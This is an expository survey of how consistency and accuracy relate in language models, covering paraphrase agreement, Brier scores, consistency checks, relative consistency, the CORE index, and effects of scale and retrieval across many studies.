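# Consistency and accuracy in AI models: how they relate across models and scale

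## Consistency, accuracy and the ways to compare them

An artificial intelligence (AI) model is accurate to the extent that its answers are true, and consistent to the extent that its answers to related questions fit together. A model can be consistent without being accurate. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (Hagström, Saynova and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of inconsistency in a language model, a system that learns from text to predict missing or following words. The model might complete "Anne Redpath passed away in" with Edinburgh and "Anne Redpath's life ended in" with London. Both sentences should end with the place where she died, so a reader who knows nothing about her can tell that the model has made a mistake, but not whether either answer is right.

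Consistency can be measured without the answer key that accuracy requires, so researchers have asked whether it can stand in for accuracy when nobody knows the correct answers.

### Accuracy and the Brier score

For questions with a definite answer, accuracy is the share of answers that match the truth. Probabilities need a different measure, since a forecast of an 80% chance of rain is neither right nor wrong if it rains. The usual choice is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, with an outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

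Suppose a model gives 80% to an event that then happens and 40% to an event that does not. The squared errors are (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.4 − 0)² = 0.16, and the Brier score is their mean, 0.10. Lower scores are better. Squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If the model had given 90% to the event that did not happen, its score would have been 0.425. A model that gives every event 50% always scores 0.25, so *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) treats 0.25 as the level of random guessing.

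### Four kinds of consistency

Researchers don't agree on what "consistency" means. *Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson et al., 2025) surveyed work from 2019 to 2025 and found that authors tend to define the word to suit their own study, sometimes in ways that contradict one another. The definitions relevant here all concern related inputs whose true answers must satisfy some relation. Consistency is the degree to which a model's answers satisfy that relation, and the definitions differ in which inputs they relate.

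The simplest test of consistency repeats one question word for word. Language models usually generate words with some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which students collected 50 answers to each question from a model, and measured consistency as the share of answers that matched the most common one. If 40 of the 50 answers are option B, consistency is 0.8. On a question with four options, the figure cannot fall below one quarter, even if the model answers at random. The figure also depends on the temperature, the setting that controls how random the word choice is. Novikova and colleagues point out that a high temperature makes a model produce words it would normally be unlikely to produce, which may exaggerate its inconsistency.

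Consistency across paraphrases is whether a model gives the same answer when a question is reworded without changing its meaning. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, compare the answers in pairs. A question with n wordings has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and agreement is the share of pairs in which the answers match. If four wordings produce Edinburgh three times and London once, three of the six pairs match and agreement is 50%, although 75% of the answers are Edinburgh. A paper that reports one of these figures cannot be compared directly with a paper that reports the other.

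Agreement of this sort usually means identical words. *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models* (2023) rejects word matching for free-form answers because it counts "I love cats" and "felines are my favorite" as a mismatch, though they express the same idea. Factual questions have a milder version of the problem. Hagström and colleagues found both Glasgow and Scotland among the permitted answers to questions about where people were born. A test for identical strings counts them as a disagreement, although Elazar and colleagues do not regard a city and its country as contradictory birthplaces.

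Some of the variation between paraphrases could be chance, so *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with the deliberate randomness in their choice of words removed. One small model, Qwen-3 1.7B, had an accuracy of 16.9% on a set of factual questions, both in their original wording and when the researchers took the majority result across paraphrases. Yet 23.1% of the questions had moved between the grades "correct", "incorrect" and "not attempted". Gains on some questions had offset losses on others, and some of the movement was presumably between "incorrect" and "not attempted", which both earn no credit.

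Consistency sometimes requires a model to change its answer. If it answers yes to "Is the ground wet?", it should answer no to "Is the ground not wet?" Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, built 350 families of such questions, each with a base question and four reformulations. A model can be much less consistent when the logical form of a question changes than when only the wording does. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini answered both the base question and its passive-voice version correctly in 98.7% of the families where that rewording applied. The figure was 72.4% for the contrapositive, which turns "if P then Q" into "if not Q then not P".

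Gu and Chen report that GPT-5.4-mini had 98.9% accuracy on the base questions but only 60.3% "family consistency". They count a family of five related questions as consistent only when all five answers are right, so their headline figure is an all-correct rate, the share of groups of related questions in which a model makes no mistake. A model whose five answers were wrong but consistent with each other would get no credit for the family.

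Elazar and colleagues keep agreement, accuracy and the all-correct rate separate, and a simple baseline in their study shows why. For each type of fact, the baseline always gives the most common answer, whatever the question is about. Its agreement is therefore 100%, but its accuracy and all-correct rate are both 23.1%. BERT-large, an early language model from Google, had lower agreement (61.1%) but higher accuracy (48.1%) and a higher all-correct rate (29.5%).

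Finally, a model's answers may be probabilities, which have to obey arithmetic. Among the ten checks of Paleka and colleagues are these:

- The probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1.
- Two wordings of one question receive the same probability.
- The probability that A and B both happen is no higher than the probability of either alone.
- The probability of A, multiplied by the probability of B given A, equals the probability that both happen.

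A forecaster that gives 50% to one candidate winning an election and 70% to someone else winning fails the first of these checks. Coherence is the ideal in which a whole set of beliefs or probabilities obeys the rules of logic and probability. Real forecasts rarely meet this ideal exactly, so any test needs a tolerance. Paleka and colleagues set theirs so that a forecaster just fails if it gives 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite.

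A forecaster that assigns 50% to everything passes the checks on opposites and paraphrases without knowing anything. It fails the check on conditional probabilities, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not the 0.5 it assigns to both events happening. The meaning of a good consistency score therefore depends heavily on which checks it includes.

### What a consistency check can prove

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, put all these tests into one form. A consistency check starts from inputs x₁, …, xₙ that stand in some relation P. The check applies when P guarantees that the true answers, even if nobody knows them, stand in a relation Q. A model f is consistent on the check if its own answers also stand in that relation:

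P(x₁, …, xₙ) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

In the Redpath example, P is "these prompts have the same meaning" and Q is "these answers name the same place". Fluri and colleagues give another example from football. A team cannot win the World Cup without surviving the group stage, so a model that gives it a 50% chance of winning must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving. The approach comes from metamorphic testing in software engineering, where programmers test whether a logical relation holds across several runs of a program. It works even on chess engines that play far better than any human, and these engines fail some of the checks.

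If a model's answers violate Q, at least one of them is wrong. If all of them were correct, they would be the true answers, which satisfy Q because P holds. The argument doesn't show which answers are wrong. When a model gives conflicting answers to a yes-or-no question and its negation, exactly one is wrong, but two conflicting answers about a place of death may both be wrong.

"Wrong" means something slightly different for forecasts, because a probability of 50% never equals an outcome of 0 or 1. Paleka and colleagues require the relation to hold for every possible set of outcomes, and also for the forecasts of any ideal forecaster that accounts properly for chance. If a set of probabilities violates the relation, no such forecaster could have produced them all.

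The inference holds only if the paraphrases mean the same thing and the question has one right answer. Elazar and colleagues had human annotators judge candidate paraphrases, with 95.5% agreement, and left out relations such as "shares a border with", for which a model could give several correct answers. Even so, Hagström and colleagues later found that the data listed both Sony and Nintendo as the maker of a games device called the SNES-CD. A model that named each company once would have looked inconsistent even though both answers matched the data. Hagström and colleagues removed such duplicates and dropped questions about official languages, where 280 of the 900 entries were duplicates.

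Passing a consistency check does not show that a model's answers are correct. BERT-large attributed Yahoo! Messenger to Microsoft under all three wordings that Elazar and colleagues show, although the question contains the right company's name. This is a systematic error, a wrong answer that a model repeats across samples and wordings, so comparing the model's answers with one another will not expose it. *When Stability Fails* (2026) reports the same problem in a scientific task. Three language models had to select genes that met a statistical threshold, and each typically returned the same selection on every run. Some of these stable selections shared no genes with the list from a standard statistical analysis, because the model either returned an empty list or picked the wrong genes every time.

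By logic alone, a consistency check can show that a set of answers contains an error, but not that the answers are correct. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) is therefore wrong to state that logically consistent language models "can be directly verified for correctness" without complicated benchmarks.

### Three empirical questions

Logic doesn't rule out that consistent answers are usually right in practice, but only experiments can show whether they are. Researchers have asked three questions about this that are easy to confuse.

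One question is whether consistency rises with scale, meaning a model's size or the computation used to train it or to produce its answers. Faghih and colleagues compared six Qwen 3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and found that the larger ones were generally more consistent when prompts were paraphrased. Greater consistency need not come from fewer errors, though. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that errors a model repeats across samples stay as frequent or become more frequent as models grow.

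Another question is whether models that are more consistent on average are also more accurate on average. The across-model correlation measures this, with each model as one data point. The remaining question is whether a single model's consistency on a particular question indicates that its answer is right, which is called per-item prediction. An across-model correlation does not imply per-item prediction, as an invented example shows. Three models each answer 100 questions in two wordings. A model is consistent on a question if it gives the same answer to both wordings, and its accuracy is measured on the original wording.

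| Model | Consistent questions | Right among them | Inconsistent questions | Right among them | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 12 (30%) | 60 | 18 (30%) | 30% |
| B | 60 | 30 (50%) | 40 | 20 (50%) | 50% |
| C | 80 | 56 (70%) | 20 | 14 (70%) | 70% |

Across the three models, consistency and accuracy are perfectly correlated, with consistency rising from 40% to 60% to 80% and accuracy from 30% to 50% to 70%. Within each model, though, consistent answers are right no more often than inconsistent ones. Pooling the 300 results would hide this. Of the 180 consistent answers, 54% are right, compared with 43% of the 120 inconsistent ones, but only because the more accurate models supply more of the consistent answers.

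Something similar can easily happen with real models, since general ability may improve both consistency and accuracy without linking them on individual questions. Paleka and colleagues found a correlation between the two across forecasting models, and attribute part of it to better models doing better on both.

People who supervise a system but cannot check its answers may have little besides consistency to measure. If more consistent models tend to be more accurate, consistency could help them choose between systems. To know which of the chosen system's answers to rely on, they would need consistency to predict whether each answer is correct.

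A model can also be more consistent than another without being more accurate, as Ding's data show. On difficult multiple-choice science questions, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave its most common answer in 89% of samples on average, against 82% for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. That most common answer was right 48% of the time for GPT-4.1 and 52% for GPT-4.1 mini. Within each model, consistency was a weak sign of correctness, with rank correlations (on a scale from −1 to 1) of 0.20 for GPT-4.1 and 0.35 for GPT-4.1 mini. Students had written their own prompts, which adds noise. When Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with one fixed prompt, GPT-4.1 was again more consistent, and both models were right 48% of the time. Two models are far too few to establish or refute a correlation across models.

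## How much consistency follows from accuracy alone

Accuracy limits how inconsistent a model can be. A model that answers every question correctly never contradicts itself, and one that makes few mistakes can do so only rarely. Accuracy and consistency would therefore be somewhat correlated even among models with no tendency to repeat their own answers. The strength of this correlation depends on how consistency is measured and how many related questions the measure groups together.

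### The bounds at 80% accuracy

Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions, each in two wordings, and gets 80% of its 200 answers right, so it makes 40 mistakes. If each mistake falls on a different question, the model answers 60 questions correctly in both wordings. If it instead gets both wordings wrong on 20 questions, it answers the other 80 correctly in both. The all-correct rate must therefore be between 60% and 80%.

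Agreement can vary widely at the same accuracy, because a model that answers a yes-or-no question wrongly in both wordings has still given the same answer twice. For example, a model might answer 100 such questions in two wordings each and get 40 of the 200 answers wrong. If each mistake is on a different question, the model's two answers differ on 40 questions, and agreement is 60%. If the model instead gets both wordings of 20 questions wrong, agreement is 100%.

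Independent errors fall between these extremes. If a mistake on one wording makes a mistake on the other no more or less likely, the model is right on both 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time (the all-correct rate) and wrong on both 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. Agreement is the sum of the two, 68%.

For any accuracies p and q on the two wordings, the limits are:

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ all-correct rate ≤ min(p, q)

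|p + q − 1| ≤ agreement ≤ 1 − |p − q|

If two systems with accuracies p and q make errors independently, they are both correct at a rate of pq, and they agree, meaning both are right or both are wrong, at a rate of pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Researchers derived these formulas to compare two systems. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) bounds the share of questions that a model and its compressed copy both answer correctly, and *Beyond accuracy* (2020) bounds the agreement between two observers, such as an image classifier and a person. The same arithmetic applies when one model answers twice.

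| Accuracy on each wording | All-correct rate: possible range | All-correct rate: independent errors | Yes/no agreement: possible range | Yes/no agreement: independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0–50% | 25% | 0–100% | 50% |
| 60% | 20–60% | 36% | 20–100% | 52% |
| 70% | 40–70% | 49% | 40–100% | 58% |
| 80% | 60–80% | 64% | 60–100% | 68% |
| 90% | 80–90% | 81% | 80–100% | 82% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

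If there were six models, one for each row, and each model's errors on one wording were independent of its errors on the other, accuracy and agreement would still have a correlation of 0.96 across the models. Part of a raw correlation between them therefore follows from accuracy alone. This is even more true of accuracy's correlation with the all-correct rate, which can never exceed accuracy.

The relation between accuracy and agreement depends on the type of question. On yes-or-no questions, if a model's errors are independent, its agreement with itself rises as accuracy falls below 50%, reaching 68% when the model is right 20% of the time. Open-ended questions allow many different wrong answers. If a model's wrong answers never match, its answers agree only when they are all correct, so agreement keeps falling as accuracy falls.

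Larger groups of questions loosen the lower bound. With ten answers to each question, a model with 80% accuracy could have an all-correct rate anywhere from 0% to 80%, and independent errors would give 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, uses "consistency" for the share of questions a model gets right in all ten runs. A model with 80% accuracy and 50% consistency gets all ten answers right far more often than it would if its errors were independent, yet the paper gives those scores as a sign of "stochastic reasoning rather than robust understanding".

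One common correction is Cohen's kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds the level that independence would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A model with 80% accuracy on both wordings and 84% agreement has a kappa of (0.84 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.5. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) notes that kappa still depends somewhat on accuracy. At 100% accuracy the formula divides by zero, and a difference between the two accuracies limits how high kappa can be. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) derives the maximum as (1 − d)² / (1 + d²), where d is the difference in accuracy. If rewording the questions lowers a model's accuracy by 20 percentage points, its kappa cannot exceed 0.62.

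### Relative consistency

*How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (Johnson and Marasović, 2023) compares a model's consistency with the values possible at its accuracy. It groups slightly different questions into bundles and defines consistency as the share of bundles in which the model answers every question correctly. In one bundle, the first question is which of two plant genera, Marsilea or Brabejum, has more species, and the second is which has fewer. The right answers differ, so a model that has only learned to associate "Marsilea" with "more" should not get both right.

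Their method counts arrangements. Suppose a test has n bundles of two questions and a model gets a answers right. Those right answers could fall in C(2n, a) different places, where C(x, y) is the number of ways to choose y things from x. The number of arrangements with exactly c fully correct bundles is:

C(n, c) × C(n − c, a − 2c) × 2^(a − 2c)

The factors count the ways to choose the fully correct bundles, the ways to choose the bundles with one right answer, and the ways to choose which answer is right in each of those.

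With two bundles and two right answers, one can check the formula by hand. Bundle A contains questions A1 and A2, and bundle B contains B1 and B2. The two right answers can fall in six ways. Two of these (A1 and A2, or B1 and B2) give one fully correct bundle. The other four (A1 and B1, A1 and B2, A2 and B1, or A2 and B2) give none.

Relative consistency is the share of arrangements that have no more fully correct bundles than the model does. A model that completed one bundle scores 6/6, or 100%. A model that completed none scores 4/6, or 67%, although it could not have done worse, because ties count in its favour. Ties matter much less with hundreds of bundles. (The paper's abstract describes the reverse, the probability that an equally accurate model would be more consistent, but the formula and the results use the share that would not be.)

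Johnson and Marasović use an invented example to show that relative consistency can rank the worse of two models higher. On 100 bundles, one model gets 65% of answers right and completes 45 bundles, while another gets 75% right and completes 55. The second model is better to use, but its relative consistency is only 37.1%, compared with 93.0% for the first. If the right answers were placed at random, about 42 bundles would be complete at 65% accuracy and about 56 at 75%.

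Similar reversals appear in published results. A program that analyses the grammar of sentences and a model that answers questions about a text had nearly the same all-correct rates, 17.3% and 17.6%. The grammar program was right on 55.3% of individual items, so independent errors would have given it an all-correct rate of about 31%, and its relative consistency was close to zero. The reading model was right on only 40.1%, so independent errors would have given it about 16%, and its relative consistency was 97.8%. Because the grammar program scored below the independence level, its success on one version of an item tended to go with failure on the other, as one would expect from a shortcut that works for only one of them.

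Relative consistency is a poor measure of how far a model exceeds chance. Johnson and Marasović describe a score of 100% as a ceiling, but one model with that score had 65.7% accuracy and an all-correct rate of 52.1%, well above the 43% expected under independence and well below the possible maximum of 65.7%. A different training method raised its accuracy to 76.6% and its all-correct rate to 64.7%. Its relative consistency stayed at 100%, but its margin over independence shrank from 9 points to 6.

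Relative consistency can also rise because a model becomes less accurate. In another comparison of training methods, accuracy fell from 66.8% to 66.3% while the all-correct rate stayed at 42.9%, and relative consistency rose from 17% to 30%. Johnson and Marasović suggest that the model may have unlearned some isolated answers without losing any complete bundles. That may be right, but a half-point drop in accuracy is weak evidence that a training method makes a model more consistent.

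The count also treats all questions as equally difficult, a more basic problem that they acknowledge. A model that always answers half the two-question bundles correctly, and has a 60% chance of being right on each question in the other half, has an accuracy of 80%. Even if its errors within each bundle are independent, it completes 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 68% of bundles, not the 64% expected from its overall accuracy. Differences in difficulty between bundles always raise the all-correct rate, so a model can look more consistent than chance because it knows some subjects better than others.

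### Accuracy at a minimum level of consistency

In *CAT*, Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues (2026) propose a framework that shows how accuracy falls as the required consistency rises. They gave eight language models multiple-choice questions with the options in ten orders and recorded, for each question, the share of orders in which each model chose the right option. They call this share response consistency, although it is accuracy on a single question.

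Minimum-consistency accuracy is the share of questions on which response consistency reaches a chosen threshold. At a threshold of 0.1, it is a best-case accuracy, because one right answer in ten is enough. At 1.0, it is the all-correct rate. Cavalin and colleagues call the plot of this accuracy against the threshold a Consistency-Accuracy Relation curve. A perfect model's curve is a flat line at 1, and any other model's curve drops as the threshold rises.

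The framework reduces each curve to one number, the CORE index. It multiplies the area under the curve by a measure of how closely the curve resembles the perfect flat line. That measure uses dynamic time warping, a method of calculating the distance between two curves. Four of the eight models had extra training on medical text, and the other four were the general models from which they started. On MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions from US medical licensing exams, the results were:

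| Model | Mean accuracy over ten orders | Right in all ten orders | CORE | Mean accuracy squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| medllama3-v20 | 0.680 | 0.404 | 0.452 | 0.462 |
| Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B | 0.659 | 0.332 | 0.424 | 0.434 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.568 | 0.390 | 0.318 | 0.323 |
| llama-3.1-8b | 0.512 | 0.269 | 0.254 | 0.262 |
| BioMistral-7B | 0.338 | 0.034 | 0.107 | 0.114 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.338 | 0.049 | 0.100 | 0.114 |
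| medalpaca-7b | 0.282 | 0.015 | 0.060 | 0.080 |
| llama1-7b | 0.197 | 0.000 | 0.029 | 0.039 |

The all-correct rate mostly follows accuracy, but Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B is an exception. It was 9 points more accurate than its general counterpart, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but was right in all ten orders on fewer questions. Someone who needs an answer that stays correct when the options are reordered would choose the less accurate model. The two models' all-correct rates were closer on general knowledge (43.5% and 45.2%), and on science questions the medical model scored higher on both measures.

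The CORE index doesn't show the reversal on MedQA because it is almost the square of mean accuracy, as the last column of the table shows. A question that a model gets right in seven orders out of ten counts at every threshold up to 0.7 and at none above it, so it contributes 0.7 to the area. The area under the whole curve therefore equals mean accuracy. The other factor is based on the curve's distance from a flat line at 1. That distance depends on the average gap below the line, so this factor is also close to mean accuracy. On three of the four benchmarks, CORE is within about 0.02 of the square for all eight models. On the fourth, a set of science questions called ARC, the difference reaches 0.09.

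Suppose one model answers half the questions correctly in every order and the rest in none, while another answers every question correctly in five orders out of ten. Their all-correct rates are 50% and 0%, but both have a CORE of roughly 0.25. The curves show this difference, whereas a single index built from their area mostly duplicates accuracy.

### Separate scores for right and wrong answers

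All these measures are higher when a model is repeatedly right, but agreement is also higher when it repeats the same wrong answer. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2024), in *How Reliable are LLMs as Knowledge Bases?*, argue that a model should be consistent when it is right and inconsistent when it is wrong. If it has learned a fact, it should concentrate its probability on one answer. Otherwise it should spread its probability over several, which makes its answers vary. On this view, an ideal model would have high error-incoherence, because its mistakes would come from variance between attempts rather than a fixed bias.

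Zheng and colleagues tested 26 language models on 3,000 questions whose answers were probably in the training data, and on another 3,000 about future events or invented people, whose answers no model could have learned. After a model answered a question, they turned the question into 20 multiple-choice questions. Each offered the model's own answer, three similar alternatives and "unsure". The consistency score is the share of the 20 in which the model chose its original answer, averaged separately over right and wrong answers.

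Models repeated right answers more often than wrong ones. On questions it had probably seen, GPT-3.5 Turbo repeated 85% of its right answers and 57% of its wrong ones when the prompt included four worked examples. But models that were more consistent on right answers also tended to be more consistent on wrong ones. The correlation across the 26 models was 0.81 with no examples in the prompt, 0.78 with four, and 0.51 when two of the four examples showed "unsure" as the answer.

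Both scores also tended to rise with model size. The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 repeated 86% of its right answers and 57% of its wrong ones, while the 70-billion version repeated 92% and 75%. Rising accuracy cannot explain the increase for wrong answers. If a model with 80% accuracy answers yes-or-no questions with independent errors, it repeats a right answer 80% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. At 90% accuracy the figures are 90% and 10%, so higher accuracy alone would raise the score for right answers and lower the score for wrong ones.

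Zheng and colleagues also calculate a net score by multiplying the rate of right answers by the consistency of those answers, then subtracting the same product for wrong answers. Llama 3 70B gave more right answers than GPT-3.5 Turbo (63.6% against 61.2%), but it also gave more wrong answers and repeated them more often. Its net score was 33.1, below GPT-3.5 Turbo's 35.5.

The test probably overstates how firmly models hold to their mistakes. The alternatives were answers similar to the model's own, so when the model was wrong, the right answer might not have been among them. A model that would have recognized the right answer could often only repeat its mistake, pick another wrong answer or say it was unsure.

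### Stable beliefs and constant answers

One can also object to trying to make wrong answers inconsistent. A person who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia will say so however the question is worded. The answers are wrong, but they express one stable belief, and a single correction would fix them all. Someone who says Sydney on Monday and Melbourne on Tuesday is no better informed. If we measure consistency to find out whether a model has beliefs at all, a repeated mistake is evidence that it does.

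In *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026) found that models answered more consistently across languages when prompts led them to work through a question in other languages, and that this improvement was larger than the gain in accuracy could explain. They also treat consistency as often valuable apart from accuracy, because other software can build on stable behaviour.

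These views conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different uses. Asking a model twice catches mistakes only if its wrong answers vary, but someone who wants to know what the model believes, or to build on its answers, needs them to stay the same. A measure meant to serve both purposes will penalize a model for something that one of its users wants.

A model that always gives the same answer, like the baseline in the study by Elazar and colleagues, is a harder case for the idea that stability shows belief. In *Accurate, yet inconsistent?*, Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz (2021) trained small language models to classify pairs of sentences, then swapped the order of the two sentences or replaced the colons in the sentence labels with brackets. Neither change affects the meaning. One model, ELECTRA-small, classified every pair in a paraphrase task as "equivalent". It was right 68.4%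 of the time, because 68.4% of the pairs were equivalent, and its consistency was 100% under both changes.

Five people who did the same task were right 59.3% of the time. Their consistency was 91.9% when the sentences changed places and 100% with brackets. On these figures, the classifier was more accurate than the people and at least as consistent, even though it did not distinguish between pairs. The human figures are rough because each person judged only 30 pairs, but a larger sample would not change the fact that the classifier's answer does not depend on the question and so cannot express a belief about it.

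People's mistakes looked different on another task, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. People were 77.3% accurate, below every model in the study, but 96.0% consistent when the sentences were swapped, so they must have repeated at least four-fifths of their mistakes. Their answers also varied from pair to pair, so a plausible explanation is that they interpreted each pair consistently but sometimes disagreed with the official label.

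RoBERTa-large, a more accurate model, was right on 90.0% of the pairs in this task but gave the same answer after the swap only 64.3% of the time. If it had been 90% accurate in both orders, its answers would have matched at least 80% of the time. The bounds on agreement imply that its accuracy on the swapped pairs was at most 74.3%, so the consistency test revealed a loss of accuracy without anyone grading the swapped answers.

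Questions with different right answers reveal a model that always gives the same answer. If each bundle contains one equivalent pair and one non-equivalent pair, a classifier that labels every pair "equivalent" gets one right per bundle. Its accuracy is 50% and its all-correct rate is zero, below the 25% that independent errors would produce. Shuffling the options, as in the tests by Cavalin and colleagues, also reveals a model that always picks the first one, but rewording the question while leaving the options in place does not.

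Some models in larger comparisons may also choose the same option every time. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, tested 34 models on paraphrased multiple-choice questions with the options in a fixed order. Six of the models, from several developers, had almost identical accuracy on each of six benchmarks, such as 22% on one and 27% on another. Random guessing among four options would have put them all near 25%. The most likely explanation is that the six models always chose the same option number and were right whenever the correct answer was in that position. If so, they would have close to 100% agreement across paraphrases with about 24% accuracy, and including them would weaken any correlation between consistency and accuracy.

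## Paraphrase consistency as models grow

Larger language models generally give the same answer to more rewordings of a question. They are also more accurate, and accuracy alone raises agreement, so the trend doesn't show that size improves consistency beyond the effect of accuracy. Using the published figures to roughly separate the two effects gives different results for different question sets.

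### ParaRel

Much of this research builds on ParaRel, a test that Elazar and colleagues created in 2021. Each fact in the test has a subject, a relation and an object, such as *Homeland*, "originally aired on" and Showtime. Each of the 38 relations has 2 to 20 sentence templates, such as "X originally aired on Y" and "X premiered on Y". Researchers put the subject into every template for its relation, have the model fill in the missing object, and compare its answers in pairs.

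The researchers let the model choose only among the objects that the data contain for that relation, because an unrestricted model might fill the blank with an ordinary word such as "tv". This makes the test easier, so agreement would probably be lower if the models could answer freely.

Elazar and colleagues tested a smaller and a larger version of three early model families, and the larger version was more consistent in each. Agreement rose from 58.5% to 61.1% for BERT, from 52.1% to 56.3% for RoBERTa and from 49.8% to 52.1% for ALBERT. Agreement didn't rise in proportion to accuracy. ALBERT, for example, gained 12 points of accuracy but only 2 of agreement.

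More training data had a less regular effect. In a series of small RoBERTa models, accuracy climbed steadily from 11.2% with one million tokens (words or pieces of words) to 38.0% with a billion. Agreement started at 37.1%, fell to 29.8% with ten million tokens, and reached 50.6% with a billion. The one-million-token model also had fewer parameters, which may explain part of the dip. *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (2024) trained the same series of models further on a reasoning task and found that accuracy and consistency both rose with each increase in the original training data.

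Training can also target agreement directly. Elazar and colleagues continued BERT's ordinary word-prediction training and added a penalty for assigning different probabilities to the candidate answers when the wording changed. On relations outside this training, agreement rose from 58.2% to 64.0% and accuracy from 45.6% to 47.4%. When they used the penalty without the word-prediction training, agreement reached 80.8% but accuracy fell to 16.9%.

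### Scale and retrieval

Hagström and colleagues ran a cleaned version of the test, ParaRel\*, on four sizes of Meta's LLaMA and on Atlas, a much smaller model that looks up passages of text before it answers.

| Model | Agreement | Accuracy | All-correct rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 67% | 67% | 36% |
| LLaMA 13B | 68% | 70% | 39% |
| LLaMA 33B | 70% | 75% | 42% |
| LLaMA 65B | 71% | 75% | 43% |
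| Atlas, 330M | 74% | 80% | 42% |
| Atlas, 880M | 77% | 81% | 47% |
| Atlas, 330M, without retrieval | 60% | 41% | 24% |

LLaMA's agreement across paraphrases rose by about one point with each doubling in size. The smaller Atlas model, which uses retrieval, scored slightly higher than the largest LLaMA with about one two-hundredth of the parameters. The paper says "90 times smaller", which doesn't match its parameter counts. The two families were trained on different data, so retrieval may not explain all of Atlas's advantage.

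LLaMA's agreement rose less than its gain in accuracy would suggest. If errors on two wordings were independent and wrong answers never matched, agreement would equal accuracy squared, or 45% for the 7B model and 56% for the 65B model. Actual agreement was much higher for both, as expected when some facts are much easier than others, but the margin shrank from 22 points for the 7B model to 15 for the 65B model. The comparison is rough because the accuracy figures come from only one wording of each fact.

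When no wording of a fact produced the right answer, agreement between LLaMA's answers barely rose with model size, from 48% in the 7B model to 50% in each of the larger ones. When at least one wording produced the right answer, agreement rose from 69% in the smallest model to 73% in the largest. The share of pairs with two right answers rose from 63% to 69%, so matching wrong answers became slightly rarer.

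Retrieval could make answers more consistent across paraphrases, because different wordings of a question may retrieve the same passages, and a model given the same passages may give the same answer. Atlas retrieves 20 Wikipedia passages for each query. Two wordings of the same fact shared 51% of their passages on average, compared with about 1% for questions about different subjects.

Hagström and colleagues tested whether shared passages were enough to make answers consistent by giving the smaller Atlas the same passages for every wording. When the passages were relevant, agreement rose from 74% to 79%. When they concerned a different subject, agreement was 61% and accuracy 42%, about the same as with no retrieval. Identical text therefore helps only if it contains useful information, and retrieval seems to improve consistency largely by supplying right answers. The 5-point gain in agreement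 probably came with higher accuracy on the other wordings, because the all-correct rate rose from 42% to 48% while accuracy on the original wording stayed at 80%.

Even with identical, relevant passages, a fifth of the answer pairs disagreed. Some of the templates are awkward English, such as "Anne Redpath died at Edinburgh" or "X is France citizen". In the six relations with awkward templates, LLaMA 65B's answers agreed 77% of the time when both templates were natural, 62% when one was awkward and 39% when both were. Hagström and colleagues suggest that language models learn form before facts and may favor a fluent sentence over a true one. For example, "X works as" reads badly when the profession that follows has no "a" or "an", and a model may prefer whichever answer sounds least awkward.

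Between LLaMA 7B and 65B, agreement between two natural templates rose only from 76% to 77%, but it rose from 56% to 62% when one template was awkward. Part of LLaMA's improvement with size may therefore be a greater tolerance for bad grammar, although the comparison covers only six relations, too few to be sure. Names that hint at the answer also raise scores. For example, a model can guess who makes the Nokia N9 from its name. LLaMA 65B had 86% agreement on facts with such a clue and 76% on similar facts without one.

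### Thirteen models with checked paraphrases

Faghih and colleagues avoided templates and let models answer freely. They used two sets of factual questions, SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, and two of mathematics problems, GSM8K and the harder MATH-500. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini wrote the paraphrases. The researchers discarded any that shared too many words with the original, that GPT-4.1 mini judged to have a different meaning, or that failed a test of whether the original and the paraphrase implied each other.

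They then compared the grades that each model received on the different wordings. Their main measures are easiest to follow with one model's results, here GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA, where it answered 76.3% of the original questions correctly:

- The mismatch rate is the share of questions whose original wording receives a different grade from the most common grade across wordings. It was 9.1%.
- The flip rates count changes in each direction. Of the questions that GPT-4.1 originally got right, 5.8% were no longer right by majority vote across wordings. Of the others, 13.5% became right.
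- Best-case accuracy is the share of questions that the model gets right in at least one wording. It was 85.7%.
- All-wordings accuracy, which is an all-correct rate, was 58.5%.

Average accuracy can hide many flips because gains offset losses. GPT-4.1 initially answered 76.3% of the questions correctly. It then got 5.8% of those wrong, a loss of 4.4 points, and got 13.5% of the other 23.7% right, a gain of 3.2 points. Its accuracy fell by only 1.2 points, although 7.6% of its answers switched between correct and incorrect. Across all 13 models, accuracy usually changed by less than 5 points and never by more than 7.3.

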